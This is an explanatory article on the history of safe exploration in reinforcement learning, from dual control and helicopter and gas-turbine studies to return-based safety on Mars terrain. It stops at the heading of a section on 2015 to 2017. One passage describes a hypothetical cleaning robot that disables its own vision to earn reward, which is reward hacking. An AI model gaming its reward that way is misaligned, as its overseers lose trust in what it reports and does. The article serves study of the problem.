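# How safe exploration moved from robotics into AI safety, and why it left the main research agendas

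## What exploration is and how it can cause harm

Safe exploration is the problem of limiting the harm a machine causes while it is still learning. It belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. To find out which actions work well, the system has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict. Some of those actions may wreck the machine or injure someone nearby. Researchers look for ways to keep the damage within stated bounds throughout training as well as afterward.

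### Reinforcement learning

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), contrasts reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised learning, where a system learns from examples already labelled with the right answer. In RL, nobody supplies the right answer. The learner, called an agent, observes the state of its environment (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the position on a chessboard) and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and observes a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run.

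The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything in the past that matters for the future. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards up to a final step. For tasks with no natural end, later rewards count for less:

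G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

In most RL problems the agent does not know the function p at the start, and has to learn about it by acting.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery lasts with probability β. Otherwise it dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. If a successful search brings in r cans on average, searching on a low battery has an expected immediate reward of βr − 3(1 − β). With r = 2, this is 1.5 when β is 0.9 and −0.5 when β is 0.5. The value of searching on a low battery therefore depends on β, and unless somebody tells the robot what β is, the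 robot can only estimate β by running such searches and sometimes getting stranded.

Many RL tasks come in episodes: runs from a start to an end, after which the environment resets. How one episode ended makes no difference to how the next begins. In a classic exercise the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, and after every failure the pole goes back to vertical. That reset is a larger assumption than it looks. It means that a failure costs some reward and nothing else, which is true of a game or a simulation and false of a robot lying in pieces at the bottom of a staircase. (The literature has a word, ergodicity, for the property that no mistake is permanent.)

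### Exploring and exploiting

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward is exploiting what it has learned so far. Exploration means taking other actions to learn what they lead to. An agent cannot do well on exploitation alone, as Sutton and Barto show with a simple experiment. They generated 2,000 problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions with noisy payoffs, and gave the agent 1,000 choices per problem. The purely exploiting agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action were low by chance, and it never tried that action again. It earned about 1 point per choice, compared with a best possible of about 1.55.

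The simplest remedy is a rule called epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the agent picks an action at random, with each equally likely; otherwise it takes the one that looks best. With ε at 0.1, the agent in the same experiment usually found the best action, but it never chose that action more than 91% of the time, because the rule kept forcing random choices after the agent had nothing left to learn from them.

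Optimism is another way to get an agent to explore. Sutton and Barto set every initial estimate to +5 in problems where the true values cluster around 0. Whatever the agent tries then returns less reward than estimated, so the estimate drops and another action looks better. Even an agent that always takes the best-looking action ends up trying every action several times. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) builds an algorithm on this idea. The agent keeps a complete model of its environment. It starts by assuming that every action in every state returns the maximum possible reward, then corrects the model using its observations. The algorithm provably reaches near-optimal average reward in polynomial time.

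Neither rule takes danger into account. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that established safe exploration as an AI safety problem, that both "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". Epsilon-greedy draws its random actions without using the estimates, so an action that has already ended in fifty crashes is as likely to be drawn as any other. An optimistic agent does stop choosing an action once its estimate has fallen far enough. But it ranks an untried ruinous action as high as the best possible action, and the ranking changes only after the agent has taken it. Amodei and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated exploration could be even worse, because an agent that consistently follows one bad plan for a long time could do more harm than one that acts at random.

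An agent receives a reward only after it acts. A designer can set an enormous penalty for crashing, and the agent will learn from it to avoid crashes, but only after it has crashed. To avoid the first crash, the agent needs information about danger from another source, such as a rule written by the designer, a human demonstration, or practice in a simulator.

### How the harm adds up

Suppose that training lasts a million steps, that the agent acts at random 5% of the time, and that in every state one action in ten is harmful. Then the random choices alone produce about

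1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5,000 harmful actions.

This total varies little from run to run (the standard deviation is about 70), and learning barely reduces it. If the agent has worked out by step 1,000 exactly which actions are harmful, it will still take about 4,995 harmful actions in the remaining steps. The total also excludes the harmful actions that the agent takes early on because it wrongly estimates that they are good.

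Designers can shrink ε as training proceeds. A steady decline from 5% to zero would halve the total to about 2,500. If ε falls much faster, the agent again stops exploring too soon and settles on a mediocre action. The example is crude because in real tasks harmful actions cluster in some states and are absent from others, and not every bad action is a disaster.

The damage done by 5,000 harmful actions depends on where they happen. In a simulator they only use up computing time. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with extra noise in its move choices to encourage exploration, and losing a game damaged nothing. On a physical robot, each of the 5,000 actions could be a crash. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced software for research on the problem, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble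 parts. At the start of training the arm has not yet learned what to do, so it may flail about and could hit anyone working nearby. A fence around the arm would prevent this, as would a switch that cuts the power when someone comes close. OpenAI argues that such simple physical measures will not always be possible for systems that work under a wider range of conditions.

One way to avoid harm from exploration is to do all the learning in simulation, and Sutton and Barto report that most applications learned from simulated experience. They add that it is often hard, and sometimes impossible, to simulate the world closely enough for the resulting policy to work well and safely outside the simulator, especially where the outcome depends on how people behave, as in education or healthcare. How much safe exploration matters in practice therefore depends a good deal on how much of the learning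 can happen where mistakes do no harm. Researchers have held very different views on that over the years.

### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

Training can cause harm even when the policy it produces is harmless. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff between them. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. They compare two learning algorithms on this task, both using epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at 0.1.

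The algorithms differ in one term. After each move, Q-learning adjusts its estimate of that move towards

R + γ max Q(S′, a),

the reward just received plus the estimated value of the *best* move from the next square. Sarsa adjusts towards

R + γQ(S′, A′),

where A′ is the move that the agent *actually makes* next, random ones included. Q-learning's estimates thus take no account of the agent's own future random moves. It learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and then keeps falling off. With four directions to choose from, a random step over the edge has a probability of 2.5% on each square beside the cliff, which over ten such squares adds up to a 22% chance of a fall. Sarsa's estimates absorb the cost of the falls, and it learns a longer route further from the edge.

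Sarsa collects more reward during training, but Q-learning has the better policy once the random moves are switched off, because it takes the shortest path and never falls. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms end up on that path. Q-learning is the better choice unless falls during training matter, in which case Sarsa is better.

RL researchers have mostly looked at finished policies. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as the field's traditional attitude, in which the quality of the policy during learning mattered less than learning to behave optimally in the end. That was reasonable in games and simulations, where failures during learning did no real damage. But Sutton and Barto count safe learning in physical environments among the most pressing areas for research. They ask how an agent can get enough experience to learn a good policy while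 doing no damage to itself or to anything around it. A more realistic aim, they add, is to make such damage unlikely enough to accept. Most work on the subject attempts something closer to the second goal, since an agent that is never allowed to take any risk may not be able to learn much.

The two kinds of harm also need separate measurements. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei use constrained RL, which gives harm its own cost score with a limit instead of including it in the reward. They measure how much reward the finished policy earns and whether its costs stay under the limit. For the learning process, they divide the total cost over all of training by the total number of steps. In the example of the million steps, with a cost of 1 per harmful action, that number is 0.005, even though the finished policy could have a cost of zero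 once its random moves are turned off.

Harm during learning is the harder of the two to prevent, because the agent meets the dangers of its environment when it knows least about them. To collect data, it has to act with partially trained policies, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in passing in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of safe RL as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints in both training and deployment. Safe exploration is the part of safe RL that deals with training. The two phases are clearly separate only if learning stops at some point. In an environment that keeps changing, an agent has to keep exploring to notice when an action that used to be poor has become the best one available. Such an agent never has a finished policy, and it makes its exploratory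 mistakes while people are relying on it.

### Wrong rewards and changed conditions

Failures of exploration are only one kind of accident with learning systems. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the different kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but one of its experiments might be to put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Its reward could be correct, with a heavy penalty for doing this, and the robot might still try it because it had not yet learned of the penalty.

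A wrongly specified reward causes a different kind of accident. If the robot is rewarded when it detects no mess, it might disable its own vision. More experience would not fix this, because the robot has correctly learned how to earn its reward. Amodei and colleagues describe such failures as ones that persist even with perfect learning and infinite data. A change of conditions after training causes another kind of accident. Cleaning strategies that were fine in the office where the robot learned them could be dangerous on a factory floor, even if the reward is right and the robot has stopped experimenting.

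These problems therefore need different remedies. A better reward function won't prevent the robot's first accident with a wet mop, and a robot that explores cautiously can still learn to switch off its camera to get more reward. In practice, the problems overlap. A robot usually has to explore before it finds a loophole in its reward, and one that keeps learning after it moves to the factory is exploring again, now around heavier machinery.

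Early researchers in safe exploration worried about physical damage to robots and to the plants and vehicles that automatic controllers run. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues recast safe exploration as an AI safety problem for any system that learns by acting. Within a few years the field had shifted its focus to language models, and most safety research agendas for them left safe exploration out.

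## Robots and controllers that could break while learning, 1960s to 2016

Control engineers faced this problem long before RL was used on robots. A controller steers a physical system, such as an aircraft or a boiler, by adjusting its inputs in response to sensor readings. If the designer does not know exactly how the system responds, the controller can learn this only by varying the inputs and measuring the effects, which disturbs the system it is meant to keep steady. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in 1960.

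### What control engineers already knew

Suppose that changing a heater's setting by u changes the temperature of a tank by bu degrees, where b is unknown, and that each reading has a random error of about 1 degree. If the tank is already at the right temperature, u = 0 is the best choice for the moment, but it provides no information about b. Changing the setting by 1 gives an estimate of b with an error of about 1. Changing it by 10 cuts the error to about 0.1 but pushes the tank ten times as far from its target. In principle, one can calculate the best compromise exactly, but the calculation must account for everything the controller might learn at every later step, so it is feasible only for very small problems.

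Most engineers avoided that calculation by assuming more about the system in advance. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the main approaches. In adaptive control, the designer knows the form of the system's equations but not all the constants in them (the weight of a payload, for instance), and the controller updates its estimates of those constants as it runs. The estimates tend to follow the latest observations too closely and may never settle on the true values. In robust control, which involves no learning, the designer states how large the disturbances and modelling errors can be and builds one fixed controller that copes with everything inside those bounds. In model predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead under explicit limits, carries out the first step and plans again. A robust version tightens the limits by a margin so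 the real system stays within the true limits even when it strays from the plan.

Engineers also wanted proof that a controller would keep the system within bounds. The standard method goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in the 1890s. The engineer looks for a function V of the system's state that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the controller is running. A system that starts where V is below some value c then stays where V is below c. Similarly, a marble released inside a bowl cannot roll out over the rim, because friction only takes energy from it. The proof relies on a model of the system, so it may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong.

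RL researchers adopted several of these ideas. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, used a generalised form of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control model, and noted that their procedure resembled what control engineers already did by hand. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, observed that control researchers mostly understood safety as stability or as keeping a system within constraints, and based their own method on a constraint. A poster by the same group, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, presents that method alongside two others, based on stability and on model predictive control.

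RL added a learner that starts with much less knowledge. Control methods get their guarantees from a model supplied beforehand, while an RL agent has to learn from its own experience, with or without building a model. The designers of safe exploration methods therefore had to decide how much knowledge to give the agent at the start, and in what form.

### Learning to fly from a human pilot

Abbeel and Ng, who were working on autonomous helicopter flight, gave the agent a demonstration. Algorithms such as R-MAX were unsuitable because they deliberately steer towards whatever they model badly, which for a helicopter includes manoeuvres that end in a crash. Aggressive exploration had already caused Abbeel and Ng's first crash, when a human pilot moved the sticks through their extreme ranges to find the aircraft's limits. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

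Their procedure has three steps:

1. A teacher performs the task several times, and the computer records the flights.
2. Using all the flights so far, the computer fits a model of how the helicopter responds. It then finds a policy that would earn close to the maximum reward if the model were right.
3. The helicopter flies that policy. If it does about as well as the teacher, the procedure stops. If not, the new flight data go into the model and the computer returns to step 2.

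On every flight the computer tries to do the task as well as it can, and it never flies just to gather data. It still learns, because a policy that does clearly worse than the teacher exposes errors in the model. The computer chose that policy because the model predicted that it would do at least as well as the teacher's. The model's prediction for the teacher's policy is accurate, since the demonstrations supplied plenty of data, so its prediction for the new policy must have been wrong. The flight must therefore have passed through situations that the model describes badly, and it supplied data about them. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and that with high probability the final policy comes within a chosen margin of the teacher's performance.

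The proof uses a bound on how far an inaccurate model can distort a prediction. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most ε everywhere, its prediction of the total reward over H steps is off by at most

H² · ε · R_max,

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. For a task of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1, an ε of 0.001 allows an error of 10 in a total that cannot be much above 100. Because the bound grows with the square of H, long tasks need a far more accurate model than short ones.

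The theorem limits the number of unsuccessful flights but not how badly any of them can go, so one could still be a crash. Abbeel and Ng's evidence that such flights are fairly harmless comes from their experience of flying many dozens of these policies, none of which had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had. The method also needs someone who can already perform the task, although the demonstrations do not have to be good. The proof requires only that they cover the situations that some good policy would encounter.

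Using this approach, the helicopter programme achieved the first autonomous performance of a wide range of manoeuvres, as Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) describe in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. One was "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, which the helicopter learned after an expert had demonstrated only flips on the spot.

### A gas turbine with a backup controller

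Industrial plants offer another source of knowledge, because most already have a working controller. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to make such plants run better without damaging them. Several of the researchers worked at the engineering company Siemens, and their test case was a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and strong humming can wreck the turbine.

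Hans and colleagues define danger through a reward threshold τ. A transition from one state to the next is *fatal* if its reward falls below τ. They then sort the states according to what can still happen:

- In a *supercritical* state, no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur.
- In a *critical* state, a safe way out exists, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.
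- All other states are *safe*.

The category of supercritical states covers damage that is still some way off but that nobody can now reliably prevent. Their turbine simulation has many such states, and a calculation with its equations shows why. At each step the agent can change the fuel level f by at most 0.05. The humming h then becomes 2fh (or f/5, if that is larger), using the new fuel level. The reward is

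4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²,

and anything below −1 is fatal. Take a state with f = 0.9 and h = 3. Arriving there earns 2.92, an excellent reward. But any fuel level above 0.5 makes strong humming grow, and it takes many steps to get down from 0.9 to 0.5. Even if the agent cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 5.1, then 8.2, then 12.2, while the reward falls to 1.92, 0 and −3.60. The turbine was lost three steps earlier, at a moment when the reward looked better than ever. An agent that judges states by their present reward will walk into this trap.

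Hans and colleagues use two components to keep the agent out of such states. The first is a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed over to a backup policy. If the estimate is too low, the agent does not take the action. The second is the backup policy itself, which brings the system back to familiar, safe territory whenever the agent reaches a state it does not know. The plant's existing controller can do this job, as long as it acts safely. Where no such controller exists, the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded data using a modified form of Q-learning's target:

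Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R, max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′)].

Ordinary Q-learning adds up future rewards, while this formula keeps only the lowest, so the resulting policy makes the lowest future reward as high as possible. The agent then explores outwards from the starting state, trying every action it considers safe at one level before moving on to the next.

In the first experiment, the backup policy was a crude fixed rule that raised the fuel if it was at or below 0.4 and otherwise lowered it. In the second, the agent learned the backup policy from 324 recorded transitions. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, and both covered much of the set of states the agent could safely reach. The second covered less because the learned backup was weaker and the agent ruled out actions earlier than necessary. A good backup policy therefore lets the agent learn more as well as keeping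 it safer. The data from both experiments were enough for one learning method to match the optimal average reward of 1.166.

Hans and colleagues called the problem "basically solved" once both components are in place, but obtaining them is most of the work. The agent estimates the safety function from data, and they listed the size of its errors among the open questions. They also listed systems with many variables, since their turbine had only two, fuel and humming.

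### Safety as being able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gave a more general definition. Roughly, an agent explores safely if it can still return to where it started. This definition doesn't require a reward threshold or a controller that already works.

Moldovan and Abbeel define ergodicity as the property that, from any state, some policy leads to any other. Most exploration algorithms, including R-MAX, have mathematical guarantees that depend on this property, and researchers tended to treat it as a harmless technicality. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems violate it. A helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift cannot get back up. Such systems would break before an algorithm like R-MAX had explored much. *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Pecka,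 2016) adds that common RL algorithms sometimes also assume that somebody can restart the environment.

An example from Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, shows how misleading averages become when a mistake is permanent. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, and on one trip in a hundred somebody there wrecks the robot for good. The safe route goes round the crowd and takes 20 steps. Per trip, the direct route earns about 89 points on average and the safe route 80, so the direct route looks better. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. Even its average total falls behind from the 23rd trip onward, and over an unlimited future that total never exceeds about 8,900 points, while a robot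 on the safe route goes on earning. (Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" mainly for rewards, to mean that the average over many robots equals the long-run average for one robot. Moldovan and Abbeel use it for the ability to get from one state to another.)

#### The definition

Physical systems almost always have some small chance of breaking, so a rule that demanded certainty of return would forbid nearly everything. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a safety level δ instead. Imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

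P(the agent reaches home from S_T) ≥ δ.

This probability accounts for both chance in individual moves and the agent's uncertainty about its environment, which it represents as a probability distribution over possible MDPs. Brunke and colleagues place probabilistic guarantees between hard constraints, which must always hold, and soft constraints, which the system only has an incentive to respect.

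Safe exploration then becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(r + ξ)] subject to P(return from S_T) ≥ δ.

Here r is the ordinary reward and ξ is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for going where the agent has something to learn. R-MAX and many other algorithms already use such a bonus, so a designer can keep the algorithm and add the constraint.

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. The most obvious of the three is to list the safe states and keep the agent inside them. This fails because safety has to be a property of policies, not states. Suppose a rover stands on a loose ledge, where every minute carries a 5% chance of sliding into a pit for good. The chance that it can still return is 81% after four minutes and 77% after five. At δ = 0.8, a policy that visits the ledge for four minutes is safe and one that stays for five is not,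 so the ledge itself can't be classed as safe or unsafe.

The definition also requires a single return policy and averages its success over all the environments the agent considers possible, because a way home could exist in each of them without the agent knowing which way to take. If one of two tunnels home will collapse and the agent has no idea which, a safe route exists, but the agent has only a one-half chance of choosing it.

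#### A small example with one trap

The remaining counterexample concerns average models, and one of Moldovan and Abbeel's own test cases illustrates it. A rover can climb a step of at most one unit but can drop down any height. It is about to drop into a hollow whose only exit crosses a square it has not yet seen. That square is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units high, and one of these heights would block the exit. If someone recalls the rover while it is in the hollow, its chance of getting home is 0.8.

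Now suppose that the rover plans with an average model, in which each attempt to leave the hollow succeeds with probability 0.8, regardless of earlier failures. The chance of escape is then 96% within two attempts, 99.2% within three, and approaches 100% with more, so the rover would rate the hollow as perfectly safe. In reality, the height of the wall is unknown but fixed, so if it is too high at the first attempt, it will be too high at every later one. Moldovan and Abbeel make a related criticism of Hans and colleagues, that they judge safety by a best estimate and ignore how uncertain that estimate is.

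Computing the correct probability is easy here but intractable in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem. Their way around this is to keep the average model and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. For an action that either always works or never works, and works with probability p according to the agent's beliefs, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. In the hollow this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The estimated chance of return, v, then satisfies

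v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v, which gives v = 0.6.

The three figures are 1 for the plain average model, 0.8 for the truth and 0.6 for the corrected model. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected figure is never above the truth, so a policy that passes the corrected test is safe. But the method is overly cautious. Here it doubles the estimated probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.4, so a rover with δ set at 0.7 would avoid a hollow that it could acceptably have entered.

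With this correction the algorithm needs two stages. It first finds the return policy with the best corrected chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that collects the most bonus while keeping the overall chance of return above δ. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, solves both stages efficiently. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs with what it sees and solves the whole problem again.

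#### The Mars experiment

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on simulated grids and then on real terrain data from Mars. A rover is a natural test case because radio commands from Earth arrive late. Moldovan and Abbeel put the delay at 16.6 minutes, long enough for the rover to drive about 20 metres. They divided an area of 2 km by 1 km into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres across. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter craters that it could not leave. It began with a rough height map from orbit and took more accurate measurements as it drove, especially of nearby squares.

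They compared the rovers by how much uncertainty about the terrain each had removed after 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy:

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon drove into a crater and stayed there. Even the most cautious of the other rovers learned more than twice as much. Where mistakes are permanent, a reckless explorer stops exploring early, so a safety constraint can increase how much it learns, contrary to the usual assumption. There was still a trade-off among the cautious rovers, as the one at δ = 0.70 learned almost five times as much as the one at 0.98. A rover whose safety constraint used the plain average model did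 as badly as the unconstrained one, even at 0.98, so the distinction in the example of the hollow matters in practice.

The algorithm takes the rover's present position as home each time it plans, so δ applies separately to each step. Turchetta and colleagues point out that this guarantees safety for each iteration rather than for a whole mission. If a rover used its full 2% risk allowance at 100 separate steps, its chance of getting through all of them would be about 13%. Most steps carry no such risk, so the real chance would be higher. But the table measures what each rover learned about the terrain, and does not show directly how many rovers a space agency would lose.

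### Enlarging a known safe area

Turchetta and colleagues also wanted to ensure that the agent could return from the states it visited, but without solving a large linear program at every step. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent already knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state s has a safety value r(s), such as a margin against tipping over, and the agent must never visit a state where r(s) is below a threshold h.

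The agent cannot test whether a state is safe by visiting it, so it has to infer this beforehand. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the safety value changes gradually between states. Specifically, they assume it is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its values at two states a distance d apart differ by at most L × d, where L is a known constant. The agent also needs a starting set of states known to be safe.

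Suppose the threshold is 0 and L is 1 per metre. The agent takes a noisy measurement where it stands and concludes that the safety value there is at least 3. Every state within 3 metres must then have a value of at least 0, so it is safe. The agent moves 3 metres to the edge of this area and measures a value of at least 2, which extends the safe area to 5 metres from the start. If the next measurement at the edge gives a value barely above 0, the area stops growing in that direction.

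A statistical model called a Gaussian process supplies the lower limits in such reasoning. From the measurements so far it calculates a best estimate for every state and a range around it, which is narrow near the measured points and wide far away from them. SafeMDP adds a state to the set it may visit only if the state meets three conditions:

- its safety value is above the threshold with high probability;
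- the agent can reach it from the existing safe set;
- the agent can get back from it by way of safe states.

The last condition reuses Moldovan and Abbeel's idea of return but separates it from the question of which states are dangerous. From the states it may visit, the agent picks out those whose measurement could enlarge the set and goes to the most uncertain one. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run (δ is the chance of failure), the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds essentially everything it could safely have reached. They believed this was the first proof of complete exploration in an MDP under a safety constraint.

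Their experiment used a 120 by 70 metre area in the same part of Mars, with a steep hill and a crater. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. When Turchetta and colleagues removed the requirement that the rover be able to return, it soon got stuck. When they removed the safety threshold instead, the rover crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A version that kept both but did not consider which measurements would enlarge the safe set stayed safe, but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations. Random exploration also ended in an attempted unsafe move.

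In the experiment, however, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower ranges of uncertainty than the proof requires, because the proven version is very conservative. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration. The rover's clean record therefore shows that the method can work on this terrain, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover the run.

The assumptions also limit where SafeMDP applies. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the task is impossible if the safety value can jump without warning, as it does at the edge of a sheer drop. The agent can never explore a safe area that lies beyond a dangerous strip. It must also know in advance where its actions lead, which is what a helicopter has to learn. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues,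 2019) later removed that requirement for systems without randomness, again by relying on smoothness.

Hans and colleagues, Moldovan and Abbeel, and Turchetta and colleagues all studied learners that must disturb a system to understand it, but none of their papers cites work on dual control.

### Good actions that nobody can undo

A drawback of defining safety as the ability to return is that many useful actions are irreversible. Delivering a parcel or demolishing a condemned building, for example, is meant to make a permanent change. Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, an action that is certain to prevent a return has a return probability of 0, so no benefit can justify it.

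In a 2011 workshop version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel deal with this by assuming that the agent's goal lies in the part of the environment from which it can return, which they say will hold in most interesting real problems. The assumption is reasonable for their example of a robot searching the rubble after an earthquake, since the robot has to come out again to be of further use. They also point out that the definition is less strict than it sounds. An action only has to be reversible eventually, perhaps by a long detour, and an action that looks irreversible at first can become permissible once the agent has seen more of the map. Neither point helps with a task whose purpose is to make a permanent change.

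*Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (Gavšin, 2011) develops a principle that earlier robotics researchers had proposed, "Don't do things you can't undo". Gavšin acknowledges that some robots are meant to act irreversibly, as a vacuum cleaner does when it removes dirt. He also acknowledges that a robot guided by reversibility alone would do nothing in most environments, since that is usually safest. He therefore makes reversibility a backup to the designer's rules, which can allow or forbid particular irreversible actions. When no rule applies, the robot estimates how difficult the action would be to undo, and does not act if the difficulty is above a limit.

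In one of Gavšin's examples, a cleaning robot has to push a chair aside to clean underneath it. If the designer has written a rule about pushing chairs, the robot follows it. If not, the robot works out whether it could go round the chair and push it back. If it can do so with reasonable effort, it moves the chair, cleans, and puts the chair back. In Gavšin's simulations, robots with no rule about obstacles learned to avoid them, because a robot that drives into a wall and then reverses the full distance ends up behind its starting point, so the second move has not undone the first.

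This division of labour answers the objection if the designer has foreseen the good irreversible actions. In a situation nobody foresaw, the robot will still refuse to take the right action if it is irreversible, such as breaking a window to let someone out of a burning room. Gavšin accepts this limitation on the grounds that harm is usually irreversible too.

Defining safety as reversibility can also permit harm. If a rover's state consists only of its position, it can run over someone's foot, drive home, and still count as having explored safely. The designer can add the foot to the state, but if the state includes everything, nothing is reversible, because every movement drains the battery and wears out the motors. Gavšin notes that in practice no action is absolutely reversible, and he measures how close the robot gets to its earlier state instead of requiring an exact match. The designer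 still has to decide which differences matter, although the definition first seems to make that unnecessary.

### How the field divided itself

By the mid-2010s, the literature on safe reinforcement learning (RL) was still small. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divided it into two branches. Researchers in one branch changed what the agent tries to maximise, while those in the other kept the goal and changed how the agent explores. Brunke and colleagues write that safe RL had only tens of publications at the time of the last review before theirs, and more than a thousand by 2021.

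The first branch includes methods that prepare for the worst case. García and Fernández reproduce an example with two policies that earn about 311 and 310 points on average. In the worst case, the first earns only about 44, while the second still earns about 310. An ordinary RL agent chooses the first policy for its slightly higher average, and a worst-case agent chooses the second. But worst-case learning can be too cautious, and in one test on a cliff-walking task it was extremely pessimistic. Other methods in this branch subtract a penalty for risk from the expected reward, or maximise reward subject to a constraint. García and Fernández put Moldovan and Abbeel's work among the constrained methods.

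Most methods in the second branch give the agent outside knowledge. The agent may begin with examples, derive its policy from demonstrations, as in the helicopter work, or ask a teacher for advice while it learns. The winner of a 2009 simulated helicopter contest used an evolutionary method whose starting population included neural networks copied from policies that flew without error. A smaller group uses a measure of risk to make dangerous actions less likely during exploration.

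García and Fernández acknowledge that the branches overlap, because an agent with a different goal also explores differently. The word "risk" also had two meanings in this literature, which matters more for the later history. In many of the papers, a policy was risky if its total reward might turn out far below the average, whether or not anything broke. In others, risk meant damage. An agent trained to avoid the worst-case reward might still make every mistake while learning, as long as its final policy was cautious. García and Fernández's definition of safe RL is broad enough for both meanings, since it covers safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safe exploration was one part of the field, and many researchers had joined the field for other reasons.

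Researchers in this area largely agreed on what counted as harm. Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop paper mentions expensive repairs to a helicopter, a household robot that damages objects or hurts people, and a self-driving car that endangers its passengers. García and Fernández refer to damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or "external entities". *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015) concerns combustion engines and gas turbines, where some operating conditions are too dangerous to measure.

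These methods also relied on designers who knew the hazards. An engineer could say how much humming a turbine would withstand, and experienced pilots could give the range of speeds and angles from which a helicopter could still land safely if its controls shut down. The rover's slope limits in both Mars experiments came from a NASA guide to the vehicle's engineering constraints, though Moldovan and Abbeel used a climbing limit of 5 degrees and Turchetta and colleagues used 30. Gavšin describes safety in robotics as traditionally the designer's responsibility. "Safe" meant that the machine stayed intact and nobody got hurt, and its builders could usually list in advance what would break it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues adopted the term for learning systems in general, including ones whose designers might not be able to make such a list.

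## How it became a named AI safety problem, 2015 to 2017

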